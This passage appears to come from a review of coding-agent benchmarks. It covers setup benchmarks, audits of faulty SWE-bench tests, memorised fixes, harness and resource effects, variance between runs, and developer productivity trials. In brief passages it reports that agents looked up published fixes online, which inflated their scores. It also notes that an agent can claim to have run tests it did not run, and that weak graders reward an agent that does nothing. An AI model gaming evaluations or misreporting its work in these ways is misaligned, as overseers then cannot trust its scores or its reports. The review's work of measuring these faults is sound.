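The next table lists the results in rough order of publication and includes two more benchmarks. RATBench, from *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), has over 2,500 projects in five languages. AES-Bench, from *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has 112 tasks in nine languages.

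| Benchmark | Projects or tasks | What counts as success | Best result when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installamatic | 40 Python | one test passes | 52% in ten attempts |
| EnvBench (JetBrains) | 329 Python | all imports resolve | 6.69% |
| SetupBench | 54, mixed languages | a command chosen for the task succeeds | 57.4% |
| Repo2Run | 420 Python | tests can be run or collected | 86.0% |
| Multi-Docker-Eval | 334, mixed languages | a new test fails before the fix and passes after it | 37.7% |
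| RATBench | Python part | share of tests that pass | 63.2% |
| SetupX | 100 Python | models find no setup fault | 92% |
| DeployBench | 51, mixed languages | the chosen experiment runs | 51.0% |
| Graph2Env | 200 Python | tests can be collected | 81.0% |
| AES-Bench | 112, mixed languages | a model judges that the tests ran properly | 75.0% |

The figures in the last column fall sharply in early 2025, recover within months and fall again by December because the projects and the definitions of success differ, not because agents' setup skills changed. Even figures within one benchmark may not be comparable. RATBench measures the share of passing tests for Python, but for Java and Rust it checks only whether the build finishes, and for JavaScript whether the packages install.

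The same tool's scores on different benchmarks show how large these effects are. Repo2Run scored 86.0% on its own projects. It scored 42.5% by nearly the same criterion on the harder projects that Pan and colleagues chose, even with a newer model. SetupX scored 92% in its own paper, but it got the tests to load in 52.5% of projects in the Graph2Env comparison. The models also differed in both comparisons, so the projects and criteria may not account for the whole gap.

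To show a trend across models, a comparison has to keep the projects, success criterion, tool and number of attempts the same and change only the model. The HerAgent results come close to this. Replacing the older models with GPT-5.4 raised the single-attempt success rate by 7 to 14 points on the four benchmarks. That is real progress, though two of the comparisons start from GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even when it was new.

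### Whether setup belongs in a coding benchmark

One argument for leaving setup out is that developers do it once and then work in the same environment for months, so a benchmark that makes the agent reinstall the project for every bug fix gives setup far too much weight. Reusing environments also helps benchmark builders. *Change2Task* (2026) starts from one working environment and examines how many tasks from the project's history it can support. *BootstrapAgent* (2026) saves what an agent learns during setup, including commands, checks and repairs, so that later agents can repeat the process.

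Experience from other projects may reduce the cost further. SetupX set up 92 of 100 projects with a store of past fixes, compared with 82 without it. Zhou and colleagues had removed any fixes that came from the test projects, so the agent was not just looking up the answers.

But developers rarely set up a project only once. A project's requirements change with its code, and outside software changes too, as it did for nine Terminal-Bench tasks. An agent that starts each session in a new cloud container needs either a saved environment or the ability to build one. The argument that setup is a one-time task is strongest for a developer with a long-running project and weakest for someone who often tries unfamiliar code, as many researchers do.

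The other argument for testing setup separately is that a single score for setup and bug fixing doesn't show how well an agent does each. Suppose one agent sets up 70% of projects and fixes 90% of the bugs in those, while another sets up 90% and fixes 70%. Both would score 63% on a benchmark that combined the two jobs. A developer whose project already runs would be better off with the first agent, but couldn't tell that from the combined score. Eliseeva and colleagues also favour separate setup benchmarks, because tests of a whole job, such as reproducing a scientific result, reveal little about what went wrong during setup.

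Multiplying an agent's separate scores for setup and coding doesn't reliably predict how it will do on the whole job. Projects that are hard to set up may also be hard to change, and an agent working in a partly broken environment may still write a good patch or may be misled by tests that fail for the wrong reason. Benchmark builders could measure the effect of setup by giving agents the same coding tasks twice, once in the finished container and once on a bare machine, and grading both patches in the finished container. A faulty setup would then lower the score only if it led to a worse patch, and the difference between the two resolve rates would show how often that happens.

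## Checking the tests and the risk of memorised answers

A working environment lets the grader run its tests, but the tests can be wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests can fail on the old code, pass on the gold patch, and still reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one.

The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task can reject correct code. A user of pylint, a program that checks Python code, reported that its diagram tool ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function named get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the user's report never mentions it. An agent can make the diagrams correct and still fail because it chose another name.

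One SWE-bench Pro task has the opposite flaw. The agent has to add a cache, a store of recent results, to a program called flipt, but the tests check only how the cache handles errors. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cache that stores and returns nothing passes these tests.

The first kind of error lowers scores and the second raises them. A benchmark can contain both, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the grading is right.

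### Auditing the tasks that models fail

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problems they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three issues in a SymPy function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

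The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks o3 struggled with. Tests that reject correct code make good agents fail, so these faults are more common among the tasks agents fail. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks. If none of the 362 tasks outside the audit had such a fault, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that the benchmark's error rate was 5–10%. They also started from failures, the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved. They checked 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. The same rate across all 85 would mean about 30 invalid tasks, or 6% of the benchmark. Extending the rate to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

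The two audits' results are closer than they look, because 59.4% is a share of failed tasks and 5–10% is a share of all tasks. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the remaining difference, since the 95% interval for 14 out of 40 is 22% to 50%. The reviewers probably applied different standards, and OpenAI's larger teams may have noticed more hidden requirements. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though its page still quotes the earlier estimate.

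Neither audit reveals much about tests that accept wrong code, because those faults are mostly in tasks that agents appear to solve. Finding both kinds of fault requires checking a random sample of tasks or all of them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reviews every task in SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents, and reports that the tests in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) reject a reasonable alternative fix. The auditors ran each alternative to confirm the rejection but relied on language models to decide whether it was reasonable.

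### Signs of memorised fixes

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a Django parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. The model's reasoning mentions that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples the company published.

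Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the corrected code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but that comment was in the project's old code and the fix deleted it. This example shows that the model remembered the project, but is weaker evidence that it remembered the fix. OpenAI found strong cases for all three models but didn't publish how many tasks they involved. The audit shows that models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores.

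Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect of memorisation by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issues, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and renamed files, functions and classes, so that Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Software translated the agent's commands back so that the original tests could grade the result. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points for four models, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

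A disguise could also make the tasks harder for an agent that remembers nothing. To check this, the same researchers disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, and that model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. But that is only 19 solved tasks, so a drop of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Knowing a project's names is also different from remembering an answer. An agent that knows Django well is more useful to Django developers, but not to a company whose code is private.

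A correct guess can also look like a memorised answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for tasks from other repositories. The result for other repositories suggests that models can get many answers right without having seen the task.

Memorised answers may raise scores most on the hardest tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded SWE-bench Verified tasks that it classed as contaminated, the top ten systems lost less than 10% of their score on tasks estimated to take under an hour, but all ten lost over 20% on tasks estimated to take one to four hours.

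### What a 30% fault rate does to a score

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February because, when it questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. In July it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task in its repository and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

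OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space although the hidden test expected two. The reviewers didn't examine the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share could be higher.

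If every broken task rejected correct code, an agent that followed all the instructions perfectly would score 70%. The best score at the time was 80.3%. For a share f of broken tasks, the score is

score = (1 − f) · s + f · b

where s is the agent's success rate on sound tasks and b its success rate on broken ones. With f = 0.3, even an agent that solved every sound task would need b = (0.803 − 0.7)/0.3, or 0.34, to reach 80.3%. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it would have to pass 58% of the broken ones.

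An agent can still pass a broken task if the fault is that its tests check too little. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and 9.4% according to the engineers. A correct solution passes these tests too, so a perfect agent would score about 75–77% rather than 70%. To score higher, an agent has to guess details that the task doesn't state, infer them from the surrounding code, or know the original fix. A difference between 76% and 80% is therefore poor evidence that one agent programs better than another.

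The same formula suggests that "extremely difficult or impossible" was too strong a description for many of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, Claude Fable 5, which scored 95.0%, must have passed at least about 70% of the faulty ones, whether by inference, luck or memory.

Dan and colleagues released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro in October. They reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. About half of these 480 tasks had faults only in the grading setup or environment. In another 190, or 26% of the benchmark, the main fault was an unstated requirement, a contradiction or an insufficient test. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate.

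One repaired task involved vuls, a security scanner. The test expected an application's name to appear as "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before the repair. Dan and colleagues compared five systems, and all five passed once the instructions said to remove ".app".

Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version, so many of the earlier failures were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark. But the original fixes were public before the models were released, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't prevent memorisation. The repairs also add detail to the instructions, which makes the grading fairer but makes the tasks less like the sparse requests that developers send.

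### Wrong code that passes

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in agents' patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. For each task, a language model first wrote tests for code that was related to the fix but that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed every existing test, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

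Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. In one Django task, a new test supplies a database password that isn't text, such as a number, and rejects 25 patches that don't convert it to text. The gold patch does, but the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords. An auditor looking for hidden requirements might call the new test unfair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, before the main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to the gold patch in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them.

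An earlier study of three systems on the same benchmark found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong on average, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). The gap between 7.8% and 19.8% probably reflects both different systems and different views of what a correct fix must do. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests for a similar share of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so lower agent scores on a benchmark don't necessarily mean its tests are better.

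DeepSWE's handwritten tests are meant to avoid both errors and to accept any implementation with the requested behaviour. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited these tests in *Veritas*. They first set aside seven of the 113 tasks, four because the gold patch didn't get full marks on their machines and three because its result changed between runs. For each of the remaining 106, they removed one block of changes at a time from the gold patch and graded what was left. In 36 of them, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks.

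Some of the removed blocks may have contained only comments or unnecessary code, so the 36 results may not all show that broken software would pass. Zhang and colleagues still consider DeepSWE's graders the strongest of the six sets they examined. Tests written specifically to judge other people's solutions can evidently have large gaps too.

### What project maintainers would accept

Code that passes a benchmark's tests may still be unsuitable for the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without being told who had written it.

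METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect differences in judgement or changing standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its attempts accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches and has an interval of about 54% to 80%. Without the adjustment, however, the average gap would be larger, at 34.9 points.

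The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. They rejected others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure. The 24-point gap therefore isn't an estimate of how often the tests are wrong.

METR also compared the two standards by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the large difference more reliable than the exact times, because few tasks in the benchmark are long.

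The agents had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may do better on the first attempt.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The share of faulty tasks could still be much higher, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also contain real mistakes, and because the 31 patches were not a random sample.

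### What the remedies leave unsolved

Dan and colleagues used blind re-implementation to check that repaired tasks were fair. An engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the gold patch followed the revised instructions, and the repair was accepted only if the resulting code passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that the instructions are sufficient, but it doesn't show whether wrong code would also pass. The engineers didn't write new tests, so 33 tasks with insufficient tests were removed. Reviewing the flagged tasks took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours.

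A language model that grades with a rubric, as in SWE-Together, can assess things that tests miss, such as readability or whether the agent explained its work. But this kind of judge may be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues checked the model judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use outside tools. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it was given the same answer twice, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. It also rejected 47 correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. Averaging several verdicts would reduce the inconsistency but wouldn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

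Fresh tasks reduce the risk of memorised answers because models can't have trained on fixes that didn't exist when they were trained. SWE-rebench, the source of the 110 newer tasks in the disguise experiment, keeps adding tasks for this reason. But a new task taken from a pull request can have the same test faults as an old one. Replacing the tasks also makes it harder to compare scores from different months.

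Private tasks can stay useful for longer if nobody leaks them, but outsiders can't check them. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, without disclosing the benchmark's contents or how it was reviewed (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

Ganhotra proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, the hidden requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. It would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard. OpenAI's audits fall short of it because the company published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task.

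Other researchers could use verdicts on individual tasks to recalculate old scores and settle disagreements like the one between OpenAI and Epoch AI. But an audit trail doesn't repair any tests, and publishing hidden requirements gives future models more to memorise. For a private benchmark, readers would still have to trust the company's description unless an independent auditor could see the tasks. An audit trail is most useful alongside the other remedies, because it shows which ones the builders used and how well they worked.

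### Why larger and interactive tasks are harder to grade

Builders of a larger task have more chances to omit a requirement or leave a behaviour untested. FeatureBench tasks have 63 tests on average. If each test independently had a 1 in 200 chance of requiring something the task description doesn't state, about 27% of tasks with 63 tests would contain at least one unfair test.

Such faults are easy to mistake for an agent's failure. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), researchers had agents rebuild old software and found 28 faults in their own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. One warning sign was that several separately written solutions agreed with each other but not with the grader.

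In an interactive task, the correct result can also depend on the conversation. If the user accepts a different design halfway through, tests written for the original design may reject what the user wanted. If a simulated user leaves out a requirement, as happened in SWE-Interact, the tool may be tested on something it was never told.

Some requests, such as a question about the code or a plan for a change, should leave the files unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass a check that looks only at the files. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose grader mainly compares databases. In 23 of the 146 tasks they checked, the correct response leaves the database unchanged and the grader checks nothing else, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. For requests like these, the grader has to assess the agent's messages. It also needs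 the record of the agent's commands, because an agent can write that it ran the tests when it didn't.

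## Running the agents and reporting the result

Even when every test is fair, a benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on the harness, on limits such as time and memory, and partly on luck. A reader who sees only a model's name and a percentage can't tell how much each of these contributed.

### How far the harness can move a score

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 79.8% of the tasks in a harness called ForgeCode and 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The margins of error are under three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. But different companies submitted the entries, and some may have tuned their harness to the benchmark.

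GPT-5.5 appears to vary less. In Snorkel AI's list of the top ten Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries, it scored between 82.2% and 84.7% in three harnesses, but a top-ten list leaves out any harness in which the model did badly.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. The agent first builds a small web server that stores records of, for example, coffee batches and subscriptions. The agent then receives up to 100 change requests, each combining about five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a calculated total. A language model picks the changes from a fixed set of types, and ordinary code generates the tests. The tests send web requests to the server and check the replies, so the agent can organise its code as it likes.

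A scenario ends when the agent fails a turn and has no retries left. The score is the average number of turns passed, out of 101, over 20 scenarios. Without retries, none of the seven open models averaged more than 6.2 turns. With two retries per turn and a detailed report of each failed test, the best average was 57.0.

Sobal and colleagues ran each model in three or four harnesses. The stronger models passed up to six times as many turns in their best harness as in their worst, while the weaker models did badly in all of them. The ranking of models also changed from one harness to another. The table shows the average turns passed by two models in OpenCode, a full-featured harness, and in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line.

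| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 57.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39.4 | 33.1 |

Each model leads in one of the two harnesses, and their averages across both are almost identical, at 36.1 and 36.3. With only 20 scenarios, neither lead is statistically significant, so these results don't show which model is better.

The large ratios come partly from StaminaBench's scoring method. If every turn were equally hard, an agent with a 98.8% chance of passing each one would average 57 turns, and an agent with a 93.8% chance would average 15. A difference of five percentage points per turn would therefore produce a nearly fourfold gap.

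Some failures had little to do with programming. OpenHands, another harness, raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and every later request in that conversation fails. This error ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 scenarios. In OpenCode, Nemotron Super lost eight scenarios because it tried to use a tool while the harness was summarising a long conversation. Agents also sometimes shut down their own harness when they meant to restart the server.

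The best harness can also depend on the feedback. Without retries, GLM-5 did no better in OpenCode (4.5 turns) than in mini-SWE-agent (6.2). Even with two retries in OpenCode, its average fell from 57.0 to 10.7 when the feedback was only that something had failed.

### The case against a single number

Gorinova and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks combine the model, the harness and the environment into one score but attribute it to the model. On this view, comparing two leaderboard entries means comparing two whole systems. The score also does little to help developers improve a system, because a failure could come from the model, its instructions, its tools or the checks on its work.

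They want leaderboards to require each submission to state the versions of the model, harness, environment and task set, and to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. They also want separate tests for the parts of a system, just as programmers test the parts of a program as well as the whole.

One objection is that only the overall score matters, because users experience the whole system. Gorinova and colleagues agree that the overall score matters but want the separate tests alongside it. They answer the objection that such tests cost too much by saying that choosing systems on misleading evidence costs more, but they give no figures. They work at Tessl, which has built its own agent system and so has an interest in the view that models are only part of the product.

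BOBA-Bench, the benchmark of 20-request chains, can be used to test their argument. Cuadron and Gupta ran four models on 58 of the chains in three other harnesses. The table shows how many chains each model completed.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |
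| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |

Five of the twelve differences from mini-SWE-agent are clear drops, and none is a gain. This supports the claim that a score measures a model and harness together. GLM-5.3-Flash ties with GPT-5.6 in mini-SWE-agent but completes about half as many chains in Codex CLI.

The same results suggest that a better harness would not stop agents from missing their own mistakes. When a chain failed in both mini-SWE-agent and another harness, the first failure came at the same request in 139 of 264 cases. The difficulty of particular requests therefore explains many of the failures, regardless of the harness.

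Mini-SWE-agent may have done better on BOBA-Bench than on StaminaBench because BOBA-Bench starts a new conversation for each request. StaminaBench continues one conversation for up to 100 turns, so its results depend much more on how well the harness shortens a long history. Sobal and colleagues had to add history shortening to mini-SWE-agent.

To separate the effects of models and harnesses, researchers need to test several of each on the same tasks. *Pairing Matters* (2026) does this by running every model in every harness, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares pairs on matched tasks from six benchmarks. The runs should also have the same limits on steps, cost and time, which can be hard to arrange. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), mini-SWE-agent had a limit of 120 commands and $5 per turn, while OpenCode had no limit on steps or cost. Both had to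 finish within 40 minutes.

### Memory, time and other settings

The computer an agent runs on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment that ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the same harness and tasks, at six levels of memory and processing power. At the strictest level, the system shut down any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment. The most generous level had no cap.

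The score rose by six percentage points from the strictest level to the most generous. Raising the cap to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts without measurably changing the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four points, because the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before.

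One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages, and if the memory limit is strict, this uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds, and it can favour one AI model over another.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under three points unless the setups are documented and matched. It also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when demand is high, but it didn't measure this.

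Benchmark builders can reduce such effects by finding a level of resources above which scores no longer change. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. The strongest models now rarely run out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Internet access can affect an agent's score more than what the model memorized in training. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history. The score fell because agents had been looking up the published fixes.

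Another setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. It can change the score even though the model's name stays the same. According to Epoch AI's page on *Terminal-Bench*, some harnesses set or adjust the effort themselves, in ways an evaluator can't see or correct.

### How scores vary between runs

Scores vary between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was over 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

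Suppose two agents are equally good, and each one's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between their single-run scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 · √2, or about 2.1 points, so a gap of up to about four points could easily be chance. If each agent's score is an average of five runs, that gap shrinks to about two points.

More runs don't remove the uncertainty from having a limited set of tasks, which the Wilson interval covers. But a comparison of two agents is more precise if it pairs their results on each task. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 of BOBA-Bench's 280 chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 170. If the two models were equally good, the chance of a gap at least this large would be 16%, according to a test that uses only these totals.

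A paired test uses only the chains on which the models differed. Opus 5.5 alone completed 38 of these and Opus 5 alone completed 21. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 3.6% of the time. The result is still borderline, because the test treats chains from the same project as independent. Outsiders can run paired tests only if the benchmark's builders publish the result of every task, not just the totals.

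The choice between pass@1 and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, can reverse a ranking. Consider two agents and ten tasks:

| Agent | Behaviour | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always solves seven tasks, never the other three | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | solves each task 80% of the time | 80% | 99% | 51% |

Agent B is better if someone checks the work and can ask for another attempt. If no one checks the work, Agent A is better on the seven tasks it can do.

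Real models differ in this way too. GPT-6.1 Sol completed BOBA-Bench chains in 50.3% of attempts, compared with 44.2% for Kimi K3. But with eight attempts at each chain, Kimi K3 completed 68.2% of the chains at least once, compared with 60.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Counting only the chains that a given model completed at least once, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in about 83% of attempts and Kimi K3 in about 65%.

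Measuring consistency requires at least two attempts per task. *Composing Task-specific Agent Harnesses at Test Time with Reusable Primitives* (2026) uses two and reports pass@1, pass@2 and pass^2. With exactly two attempts, pass@1 is the average of pass@2 and pass^2, so readers can calculate any one of the three from the other two.

### What a usable report states

Gorinova and colleagues don't ask for the number of runs, the limits or the cost. The table below includes these along with the details they do ask for, using the main BOBA-Bench run as an example.

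| What to state | BOBA-Bench |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | ten named models, with the effort setting for each |
| Harness and version | mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 |
| Limits | two hours of running commands per chain and 64,000 output tokens per response; no limit on model calls |
| What the agent can look up | no internet access and no later project history |
| Environment | supplied, with all packages installed |
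| User | no simulator; 20 fixed requests, with no feedback |
| Number of runs | eight per chain |
| Score and 95% interval | 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 61.3% to 71.9% |
| Runs that broke down | counted as failures |
| Cost | model calls per chain; dollar estimates only for earlier runs of five models |

If a language model plays the user, the report should name that model and publish its instructions, because the choice of model can change the score, as it did in SWE-Interact.

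The report should also list any tasks the evaluators left out. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark, which is more than many of the gaps between models on a leaderboard.

Cost is most useful alongside the success rate. In Cuadron and Gupta's earlier runs, which kept one conversation open for the whole chain, an attempt cost an estimated $16.68 with Claude Fable 5, $22.03 with GPT-6 Astra and $9.88 with Kimi K3. Dividing by the share of chains each model completed gives about $25, $42 and $20 per completed chain. Kimi K3 is still the cheapest, but it costs only about 20% less than Fable 5 per completed chain, compared with about 40% less per attempt. These figures leave out the cost of finding and repairing the failures.

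Finally, a reported score should include the version of the task set. After Terminal-Bench changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, agents solved some of them for the first time. Readers can now tell from its version number whether old results still count. If the first number changes, evaluators must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

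## How well scores predict real work, and what a broader evaluation adds

Readers can learn from a careful report how an evaluator obtained a score, but not whether agents with higher scores do more useful work. Researchers have to measure real work to find that out, and most have done so by comparing developers who use AI tools with developers who don't.

### Trials with working developers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools such as the code editor Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to speed up the work.

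The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the trial measured the developer's own time, which a resolve rate leaves out. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its patch takes 25. If the agent's resolve rate is 80% and the developer does the job by hand when it fails, the average is 25 + 0.2 · 60, or 37 minutes. If instructing and checking take 50 minutes instead, the average is 62, so an agent with the same resolve rate makes the developer slightly slower.

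*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR began in August 2025. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

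Becker and colleagues consider these results unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. These choices remove the cases in which AI helps most, so METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than measured. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the speed-up at 5% to 25%, depending on the developers and tasks, using assumptions that deliberately favour high values.

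Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a May 2026 METR survey, respondents thought AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back to March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The trial involved different people and measured time, not value, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

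Other studies also disagree with each other. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished tasks 21–56% faster with AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some field experiments found a significant rise in the number of merged pull requests, while others found no significant change. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 markers of productivity in the literature, and a typical study uses five of them. The choice of marker can change the conclusion. In a study covered by MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

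None of this directly tests whether a higher benchmark score predicts a larger benefit. Testing that requires people to work with different models. A trial that compares AI with no AI can show that a good score doesn't guarantee a speed-up.

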